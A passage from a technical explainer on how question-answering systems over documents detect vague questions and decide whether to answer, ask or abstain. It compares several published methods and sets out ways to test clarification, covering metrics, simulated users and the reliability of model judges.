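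The researchers also tested the trained Granite-4.0-micro on conversations about banking and telecommunications, which were not in its training data. It classified 92.6 and 90.2 per cent of the questions correctly, about the same as on familiar subjects (92.4 per cent). The best untrained models reached 70.4 and 71.9 per cent. The test shows that the skill carries over to new subjects, but not whether it carries over to new kinds of vagueness, because the researchers made the ambiguous and deceptively clear questions by the same process as before. In banking, GPT-4o's clarifying questions had a higher F1 score than the trained model's (89.8 against 81.6 per cent), although GPT-4o flagged only 42 of the 79 ambiguous questions and the trained model flagged 69.

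### Letting the model read its own answers

Belief-Augmented Generation (BAG), which Baan and colleagues introduced in May 2026, requires no training. It uses the fact that a model's answers to the same question often vary, and has the model examine that variation before it replies:

1. The model answers the question ten times, and the system keeps the full text of each answer.
2. The system puts the question and the ten answers into a new prompt. The model reads them and decides whether to answer, ask or abstain, then writes the reply.
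3. If the model asks and the user responds, it can answer straight away or repeat the process. In a second round, it draws ten new answers based on the whole conversation and then either answers or abstains.

Suppose the search for the leave question has returned all three passages. Five of the ten answers say London staff get 28 days, three say Berlin staff get 30, and two say Boston staff get 20. The answers differ, but each is linked to an office, so the model asks "Which office do you work in?" The employee replies "Boston". In the second round, nine answers say 20 days and one says 28. The instructions allow an answer if more than 70 per cent agree, so the employee gets "20 days".

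Answers can also vary because the model lacks the information. If an employee asks about leave in Madrid, which the handbook doesn't cover, the ten answers might range from 22 to 30 days for no reason. Asking the employee for more detail wouldn't help, so the model should decline to answer.

Baan and colleagues tried three prompts for making this distinction. In the simplest, they tell the model to ask if the question is unclear and to abstain if the answers contradict one another too much. In the most detailed, they have it group the answers by meaning and write a reading of the question that would lead to each group's answer. If two or three groups each have a sensible reading, the model asks. If it finds no sensible readings, or too many to sort out, it abstains.

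In practice, models often failed to make the distinction, because they can nearly always think of a reading of the question that would explain the different answers. When the ten answers named different actors for the same film role, a model sometimes invented further adaptations of the film to explain them. For the Madrid question, it might invent two types of contract and ask the employee which one they have.

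### What the samples add

Baan and colleagues tested BAG on 1,832 questions from AmbigQA, using six models from 2024 and 2025. The models answered from memory. For each ambiguous question, only one randomly chosen reading counted as correct. When a model asked for clarification, Gemini-2.5-Flash simulated a user who had that reading in mind. Gemini-2.5-Flash also judged the final answers.

They compared BAG with three alternatives. In the first, the model simply answered. In the second, it received a clear version of the question. In the third, it received instructions on when to ask or abstain, but no sampled answers. The last two columns of the table include the second round.

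| Model | Simply answers | Given a clear question | Instructions only | BAG, best of three prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 33.9% | 36.3% | 41.5% | 44.7% |
| OLMo2-13B | 45.3% | 49.6% | 46.8% | 55.6% |
| OLMo3-7B | 24.7% | 25.2% | 29.5% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.1% | 33.7% | 34.6% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.1% | 42.8% | 42.8% | 63.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 59.1% | 68.7% | 67.4% | 69.8% |

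Most of Gemini-2.5-Flash's gain came from having permission to ask or abstain, and the sampled answers added at most 2.4 points to what instructions alone achieved. The samples helped the OLMo3 and Qwen3 models much more. Results also depended on the prompt, with Qwen3-8B scoring 60.2 per cent with one BAG prompt and 40.8 per cent with another.

The percentages leave out the questions on which a model abstained, so they can rise without any more correct answers. If Qwen3-14B gets 40 of 100 questions right and then declines 37 that it would have got wrong, its accuracy rises from 40 per cent to about 63 per cent (40/63). This is roughly what happened with the Qwen3 models, whose gains came mainly from abstaining. They often lacked the facts needed to answer, and even a clear version of the question barely helped. A retrieval system can get the missing facts from its documents, so clarification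 might help it more, but Baan and colleagues did not test this.

The models chose sensibly which questions to answer. Averaged over the three prompts, Qwen3-14B's ordinary answer would have been right for 68.5 per cent of the questions it answered directly, but for only 12.2 per cent of those on which it abstained. The models were worse at choosing when to ask. AmbigQA labels as ambiguous 63.9 per cent of the questions that Gemini-2.5-Flash asked the user to clarify, compared with 53.6 per cent of those it answered directly. With instructions alone, the share of ambiguous questions among those it asked the user to clarify was higher, at 76.7 per cent.

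Tang and colleagues later tested BAG on four other models, including GPT-5.5. They found that in most settings it was little better at choosing between answering, asking and abstaining than a system that always does the same thing. They counted abstaining as the right choice when a model could itself produce none of the valid answers, answering when it could produce one, and asking when it could produce several. This standard suits their own method, which estimates that number, better than it suits BAG.

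BAG also requires a lot of computation. A first round takes eleven calls to the model instead of one, and a second round takes eleven more. The ten samples can run in parallel, which limits the delay, but in a retrieval system each would also have to process the passages. Shorter samples need less computation, but they tend to drop phrases such as "in the US" that link an answer to one reading of the question. With one-sentence samples and the simplest prompt, Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell from 63.8 to 52.6 per cent, though OLMo3-7B's rose by four points. The IBM check needs only two runs of a small model, plus the initial work of making and reviewing training examples.

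### What each method can miss

The table applies both methods to the leave example. The entries follow from how the methods work, since neither study tested these cases.

| Situation | Trained check | BAG |
|---|---|---|
| The search returns the passages for all three offices | Should ask, if it notices that the answer depends on the office | Asks if the samples differ, but answers "28 days" if they all agree |
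| The search returns only the London passage | Probably lets the question through | Probably answers "28 days" |
| The employee mentioned Berlin earlier | Should let the question through | Answers "30 days" if the samples take the earlier message into account |
| The employee asks about Madrid | Can't abstain, so the main model has to | Should abstain, but may invent an ambiguity |

BAG's main weakness is that its samples can all share the same wrong reading of the question. For about half of the AmbigQA questions, all ten of Gemini-2.5-Flash's samples gave the same answer. Drawing more samples won't help if the model keeps reading the question the same way.

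Asking the model for every plausible answer may work better. Tang and colleagues compared the lists that models wrote on request with 50 ordinary samples from the same models. GPT-5.5's lists had an average F1 about 7 points higher than its samples, but the small Qwen3-4B's lists were about 10 points lower than its samples. Their method, CircleClar, checks each listed answer by having the model write a clear question for it, such as "How many days of leave do Boston staff get?", and answer that question afresh several times. CircleClar keeps the answer only if the model reliably gives it again. This removes many invented answers, but it can't add any that the model didn't list.

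None of these methods is likely to help if the search returns only the London passage. A developer would first have to change the search, for example so that it retrieves the handbook's leave policy for every office.

A third option is to suggest a different question. *Query Suggestion for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Dynamic In-Context Learning* (Spaeh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this when a business assistant lacks the tools or data to answer. The system replaces specific values in earlier questions with placeholders, as in "How many invoices were processed in [timespan]?", and records which of these patterns the assistant could answer. It then uses the closest examples to write a similar question that should work. In tests with three assistants based on GPT-4o, its suggestions were answerable more often than those of two simpler methods.

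This would suit the employee who asks about Madrid, since the system could offer the figures for the offices the handbook covers. But the results don't apply to vague questions. Spaeh and colleagues scored each suggestion on whether the assistant could answer it and how similar it was to the original question. "How many days of leave do I get in London?" would score well on both, even if the person asking worked in Boston.

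## How to test a system for this fault

The leave system in the constructed example is right 95 per cent of the time when the question names the city. A team that tests it only on such questions will record 95 per cent and miss the error that leads the Boston employee to plan eight days too many. On clear questions, a system that always guesses gives the same replies as one that asks exactly when it should, because there is nothing to clarify. A larger set of clear questions would not separate them, and might even favour the guesser, since a system that sometimes asks will occasionally do so needlessly and lose marks.

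How far such a test overstates accuracy depends on v, the share of real questions that are vague:

accuracy in use = (1 − v) × accuracy on clear questions + v × accuracy on vague questions

For the leave system, this gives about 90 per cent if a tenth of questions are vague.

A useful test therefore needs vague questions whose intended meaning the tester knows. Testers can make these by stripping details from complete questions, as Wen and colleagues did. Two of the researchers checked the stripped questions by hand, revising 6 per cent that read unnaturally and 8 per cent whose technical terms still needed obscuring. The researchers also applied the method to real users' final questions and had GPT-4o guess which of two vague versions a person had written. It was right 58 per cent of the time in one run and 54 per cent in another, close to chance. But their list of what people leave out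 came from only three junior researchers. People who consult a staff handbook probably omit other things, such as their office, grade or start date, so a team should read its own logs before deciding what to strip.

### A diagnosis in four cells

A low score on vague questions can also come from poor search or poor reading. To separate the causes, a team can run the full and vague versions of each question twice, once with ordinary search and once with the right passages supplied by hand. The score in each of the four conditions is the share of askers who get the figure that is correct for their case, after answering at most one clarifying question.

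For the vague version, the tester has to supply the passages for every possible reading. If a Berlin employee's vague question comes with only the Berlin page, the model will answer "30 days" and appear to have handled the vagueness, even though the tester supplied the missing detail.

The scores below are invented, but they show the patterns to look for.

| Full question, ordinary search | Full question, passages supplied | Vague question, ordinary search | Vague question, passages supplied | Likely cause |
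|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 97% | 47% | 48% | The query lacks a detail, and the model guesses even with every reading in front of it |
| 95% | 97% | 47% | 96% | The query lacks a detail, and the search hides this by returning only one reading |
| 60% | 97% | 30% | 48% | The search misses the right documents, even for full questions |
| 62% | 64% | 31% | 32% | The model misreads good documents |

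It is best to start with the two scores for the full question. The gap between them is the most that better search could add. The errors that remain when the right passages are supplied are mostly due to misreading or mistakes in the answer key. In the top row, perfect search would add two points on full questions and one on vague ones, so improving the index would raise the scores very little.

The results from the two vague cells then help to choose the remedy. If the model asks for clarification once it sees all three offices, the search needs to fetch all three. If the model still answers "28 days", it needs different instructions or a separate check like the one IBM trained. Real systems will show a mix of these patterns. With 100 questions in each cell, a score near 50 per cent is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so small differences between cells could easily be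 due to chance.

### Why not ask the model what went wrong?

Having the model name the cause of its uncertainty would take less effort. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, ACL 2025) tested this with ConfuseBench, a benchmark of 650 cases from five datasets: 250 with missing documents, 250 with an ambiguous query and 150 beyond the model's ability.

They built the cases by making comparisons much like those in the four cells. If a model failed when given the right documents, they attributed the failure to limited ability. If it succeeded, they removed some of those documents, added newly retrieved ones, and attributed any subsequent failure to missing documents. For ambiguity, they used questions from AmbigQA or had GPT-4o remove information from clear ones. They classed a question as ambiguous if the model failed on it but succeeded when given the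 clarification.

Six models from 2024 or earlier then had to choose between searching again, asking the user and reasoning step by step. The best, Qwen2.5-72B, chose correctly in 55 per cent of cases. GPT-4o managed 49 per cent and Llama-3-70B 41 per cent, while a model that blamed the user every time would have scored 38 per cent (250/650). Llama-3-70B came close to doing that. It recognised 97 per cent of the ambiguous queries, but only 12 per cent of the cases with missing documents and 2 per cent of those beyond its ability. GPT-4o's rates were 76, 19 and 20 per cent. (Those three rates imply an overall accuracy of 41 per cent for GPT-4o, not 49, so the exact figures are doubtful, though the leaning towards ambiguity is plain.)

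In one of the paper's examples, the user asks for the best yoga class in New York and the search returns a page about classes in London. The model may then ask whether the user means London. The query was clear and the search had failed, but the model relied more on the page than on the query.

This seems to contradict Su and Cardie, who found that GPT-4o almost never asked. The prompts probably explain the difference. Liu and colleagues told the models that the query was hard to answer and didn't give them the option of answering it. Their benchmark therefore tests whether a model can explain a problem, not whether it notices one.

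They got better results by having the model write its follow-up question first and then checking whether that question had more than one sensible answer. To check, they gave the model an invented answer and asked for a different one. For "Which city are you referring to?", a model given "New York" can easily offer "London", so only the user can answer. For "What yoga classes are there in New York?", it tends to repeat the answer it was given, which suggests that the answer is a fact to look up. If the follow-up repeats the original query, the model probably needs to reason further. The method raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 61 per cent, which still leaves about four diagnoses in ten wrong. Ren and colleagues reported similar trouble in 18 leading models. For now, changing the inputs and comparing the scores is the safer way to find the cause.

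### What counts as asking

Suppose the leave system replies "London 28 days, Berlin 30, Boston 20." This reply passes under Kirichenko and colleagues' judging instructions for AbstentionBench, which count answering for each possible reading as abstention. Su and Cardie's judge would count it as a plain answer. The table applies the wording of four studies to the five possible replies. A judge might rule differently on the cells marked "probably".

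| Reply | Kirichenko and colleagues: abstains? | Xie and colleagues: abstains? | Wen and colleagues | Su and Cardie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You get 28 days." | No | No | Unaware | Answer only |
| "Assuming you work in London, you get 28 days." | Probably yes | Probably no | Assume | Answer only |
| "London 28 days, Berlin 30, Boston 20." | Yes | Probably yes | Probably Assume | Answer only |
| "Which office do you work in?" | Yes | Yes | Ask | Clarifying question |
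| "I can't give you a figure." | Yes | Yes | No clear place | Refusal |

The published rates are therefore not comparable. GPT-4o abstained on an average of 69 per cent of the questions that called for it in AbstentionBench, but asked for clarification on 0.5 per cent of the ambiguous questions in Su and Cardie's test without passages. The questions also differed, so the labels don't explain the whole gap, but nobody could infer one rate from the other.

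Some replies combine several of these behaviours, such as "You get 28 days in London. Which office are you in?" Wen and colleagues require one label per reply, which here would probably be Assume because the question comes after the answer. Su and Cardie allow several labels, so this reply would count as both an answer and a clarifying question.

Overlapping labels suit a team's own test better because they preserve more information. For each reply, the team can record separately whether it gives a figure, states an assumption, covers several readings, asks a question or declines. The team can use these five yes-or-no labels to approximate any of the four studies' rates, and can later change which replies it counts as acceptable.

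### Measuring the questions a system asks

Four measures cover most of what a team needs to know:

recall = vague questions on which the system asks / all vague questions

precision = vague questions on which the system asks / all questions on which it asks

accuracy after the reply = correct final answers / conversations in which the system asked and the user replied

extra turns = clarifying questions asked / all users' questions

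As an example, the table compares two systems, each tested on 100 vague and 100 clear questions. The last two rows apply the same rates to 1,000 real questions, assuming 10 per cent of them are vague.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Asks on vague questions | 10 of 100 | 93 of 100 |
| Asks on clear questions | 1 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Recall | 0.10 | 0.93 |
| Precision on the test set | 0.91 | 0.70 |
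| Clarifying questions per 1,000 real questions | 19 | 453 |
| Precision on real questions | 0.53 | 0.21 |

Ranking the systems by precision alone would favor A, even though it guesses on 90 of the 100 vague questions. B would rank first on recall alone, but it would interrupt nearly half of all users, and 360 of its 453 interruptions would be needless.

Precision falls in real use because clear questions are so much more common there than in the test. If r is the recall and f is the share of clear questions on which the system asks, then

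precision = r × v / (r × v + f × (1 − v))

B's precision is 0.93 × 0.1 / (0.93 × 0.1 + 0.40 × 0.9) = 0.21. Kirichenko and colleagues found that precision was close to 1 on most of their datasets, so they concentrated on recall. But several of those datasets pair each unanswerable question with an answerable one, so the same models might well have lower precision on ordinary traffic.

A's figure is uncertain, because one needless question in 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.2 to 5.4 per cent, which would put A's precision in real use anywhere from 0.86 down to 0.17. To narrow this range, a test set should contain several times as many clear questions as vague ones.

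Accuracy after the user's reply needs to be measured separately because a system can ask a good question and still answer badly. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) calls answering after clarification the bottleneck in its title. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools on a user's behalf, lists several ways an agent can waste a reply, such as dropping the original requirements once it has the new detail, or asking several questions at once and matching the answers to the wrong ones.

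B asks about 93 vague queries. If it then answers 95 per cent of them correctly, it gets 88 right. If it answers 60 per cent correctly, it gets 56 right, which is 12 more than the 44 it would have got by guessing. Whether those 12 are worth 93 extra turns depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, and B's needless questions add more turns.

The count of extra turns should include repeated and irrelevant questions. GPT-5.4 asked many of these when Dutta and colleagues told it to ask. Tokens per correct reply, the measure Xie and colleagues use, can't replace this count because it measures computation but not the user's time.

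### Users who answer too helpfully

Few teams can get people to answer a system's questions thousands of times, so a language model usually plays the user in tests that measure accuracy after the reply. This can inflate the system's score. Suppose the leave system asks, "Could you tell me more?" A simulated user that has the full question may answer, "I work in Berlin and I'd like to know my annual leave." The system then gives the right figure and gets credit for its question, even though a real employee would not have known what to say.

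*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start and objected less when a conversation went wrong. Models acting as evaluators often gave more favourable ratings than people did. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites earlier work in which simulated searchers and pupils showed more knowledge than real ones would have.

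The choice of simulator also affects the results. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent succeeded on 67.0 per cent of retail tasks when the customer was Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 and on 75.9 per cent when it was Sonnet 4.5. A team that upgraded its simulator between two tests could mistake a higher score for an improvement in its agent.

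They also had people do 18 of the tasks. On the moderately difficult ones, where the agent had succeeded 60 per cent of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded 39.0 per cent of the time with participants in the United States. But on the hardest tasks, where it had failed all five simulated runs, it succeeded with 30.8 per cent of people. Some of that improvement is probably chance, since the researchers had picked those tasks because all five runs failed.

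The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4 per cent) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6 per cent). Testing with only one simulated customer would not reveal this difference.

Stricter instructions for the simulated user help. In *Clarification Is Not Enough*, the simulated user gives the missing detail only if the model's question matches a reference question in meaning, and otherwise replies "irrelevant". A vague question like "Could you tell me more?" would probably fail, but so might a sensible question that the dataset's makers hadn't thought of. Liu and colleagues use a compromise that would suit most teams. Their simulated user doesn't know the answer and responds only to what the model asked, in at most 50 tokens.

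Real users also give less helpful answers than that. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) simulates six kinds of user, and only one gives a precise and correct reply. The others are vague, wander off the subject, contradict themselves, get facts wrong or refuse to clarify. Tests of the leave system could usefully include an employee who answers "Which office do you work in?" with "the main one".

Some evidence suggests that simulated users can be good enough. *AppWorld-UL* reports that a manual review of 312 simulated replies found only four to be wrong. But the review checked whether a person with the same information would respond similarly. That is an easier standard to meet than being as impatient or forgetful as real users. A separate risk, according to *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), is that a simulated user who excuses an agent's errors and accepts imperfect work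 can make the agent seem more capable than it is.

### How far to trust the judge

A language model usually labels the replies as well. The four studies checked their judges to very different degrees.

| Study | Judge | Replies labelled by people | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirichenko and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 300, half of them used for the final check | 88% |
| Xie and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 84% |
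| Wen and colleagues | GPT-5.4 mini | About 192 | κ = 0.92 |
| Su and Cardie | GPT-5 nano | None reported | None reported |

The last column mixes two scales. Cohen's kappa is

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If 95 of 100 replies are plain answers, a judge that calls every reply a plain answer agrees with people 95 per cent of the time but has a kappa of 0. Percentage agreement can therefore be high even for a judge that never spots a clarifying question, so the kappa of 0.92 is the most reassuring figure in the table. However, Wen and colleagues developed their categories partly by reading the same 192 replies. Agents asked for clarification in only about 3 per cent of all runs, so the sample may have included as few as six requests for clarification.

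Agreement between models is weaker evidence. Xie and colleagues compared three model judges, which agreed on abstention 92.3 per cent of the time on average. Their main judge agreed with a person less often than that, so the models may be making some of the same mistakes.

Judges with similar accuracy can also make different errors. In tests by Kirichenko and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o were both right about 88 or 89 per cent of the time. Llama found 83 per cent of the abstentions, and 86 per cent of the replies it flagged were abstentions. GPT-4o found 77 per cent of the abstentions, but 96 per cent of its flags were right. The judge's instructions also included whether each question called for abstention, which could have swayed it in doubtful cases.

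Errors like these matter most when the behaviour is rare. Llama 3.1 8B's published figures imply that it wrongly flags about 9 per cent of replies that don't abstain, so a system that never abstained would appear to do so on about one question in eleven. A team that knows its judge's error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (judge's recall − false-alarm rate)

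With this judge, a measured rate of 12 per cent would mean a true rate of about (0.12 − 0.09) / (0.83 − 0.09) = 4 per cent.

In Su and Cardie's study, the labels given by the judge, GPT-5 nano, contradict one another. For GPT-4.1 on ambiguous questions without passages, the judge marked 99.5 per cent of replies as containing an answer, 0.3 per cent as asking a question and none as refusing. At least 99.2 per cent must therefore have contained only an answer, but the judge gave that label to only 91.7 per cent. Clarifying questions were so rare that this error doesn't overturn the finding, but a difference of a few points between two models could be noise. It is safer to have the judge decide only whether a reply answers, asks or refuses, and let a program combine those labels.

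### A procedure for a team

1. Draw at least 200 real questions from the logs, each with the conversation before it. Two people independently mark which are vague in context, then settle their disagreements. If 20 of 200 are vague, the true share is probably between 7 and 15 per cent.
2. For each vague question, write out a full version for every plausible reading, with its correct answer, and estimate from staff or customer records how many users mean each. Where one reading dominates, a stated assumption may be the best reply, so decide now which replies to accept.
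3. Add several times as many clear questions, including some that look vague until one reads the earlier messages. Place some of the vague questions late in a conversation, after a run of easy ones.
4. Run the four cells. If the full questions already score badly, repair the search or the reading before working on clarification.
5. Have a model label each reply on the five yes-or-no points. Check by hand every reply that it marks as asking, and at least 100 of the others.
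6. Let a simulated user with strict instructions reply to the clarifying questions. Calculate the four measures, weighting precision and extra turns by the share of vague questions found in step 1.
7. Try the best version on a few dozen real users from different offices, without telling them what the test is about. Repeat steps 4 to 6 whenever the model, the prompt or the document collection changes, keeping the same judge and the same simulated user.
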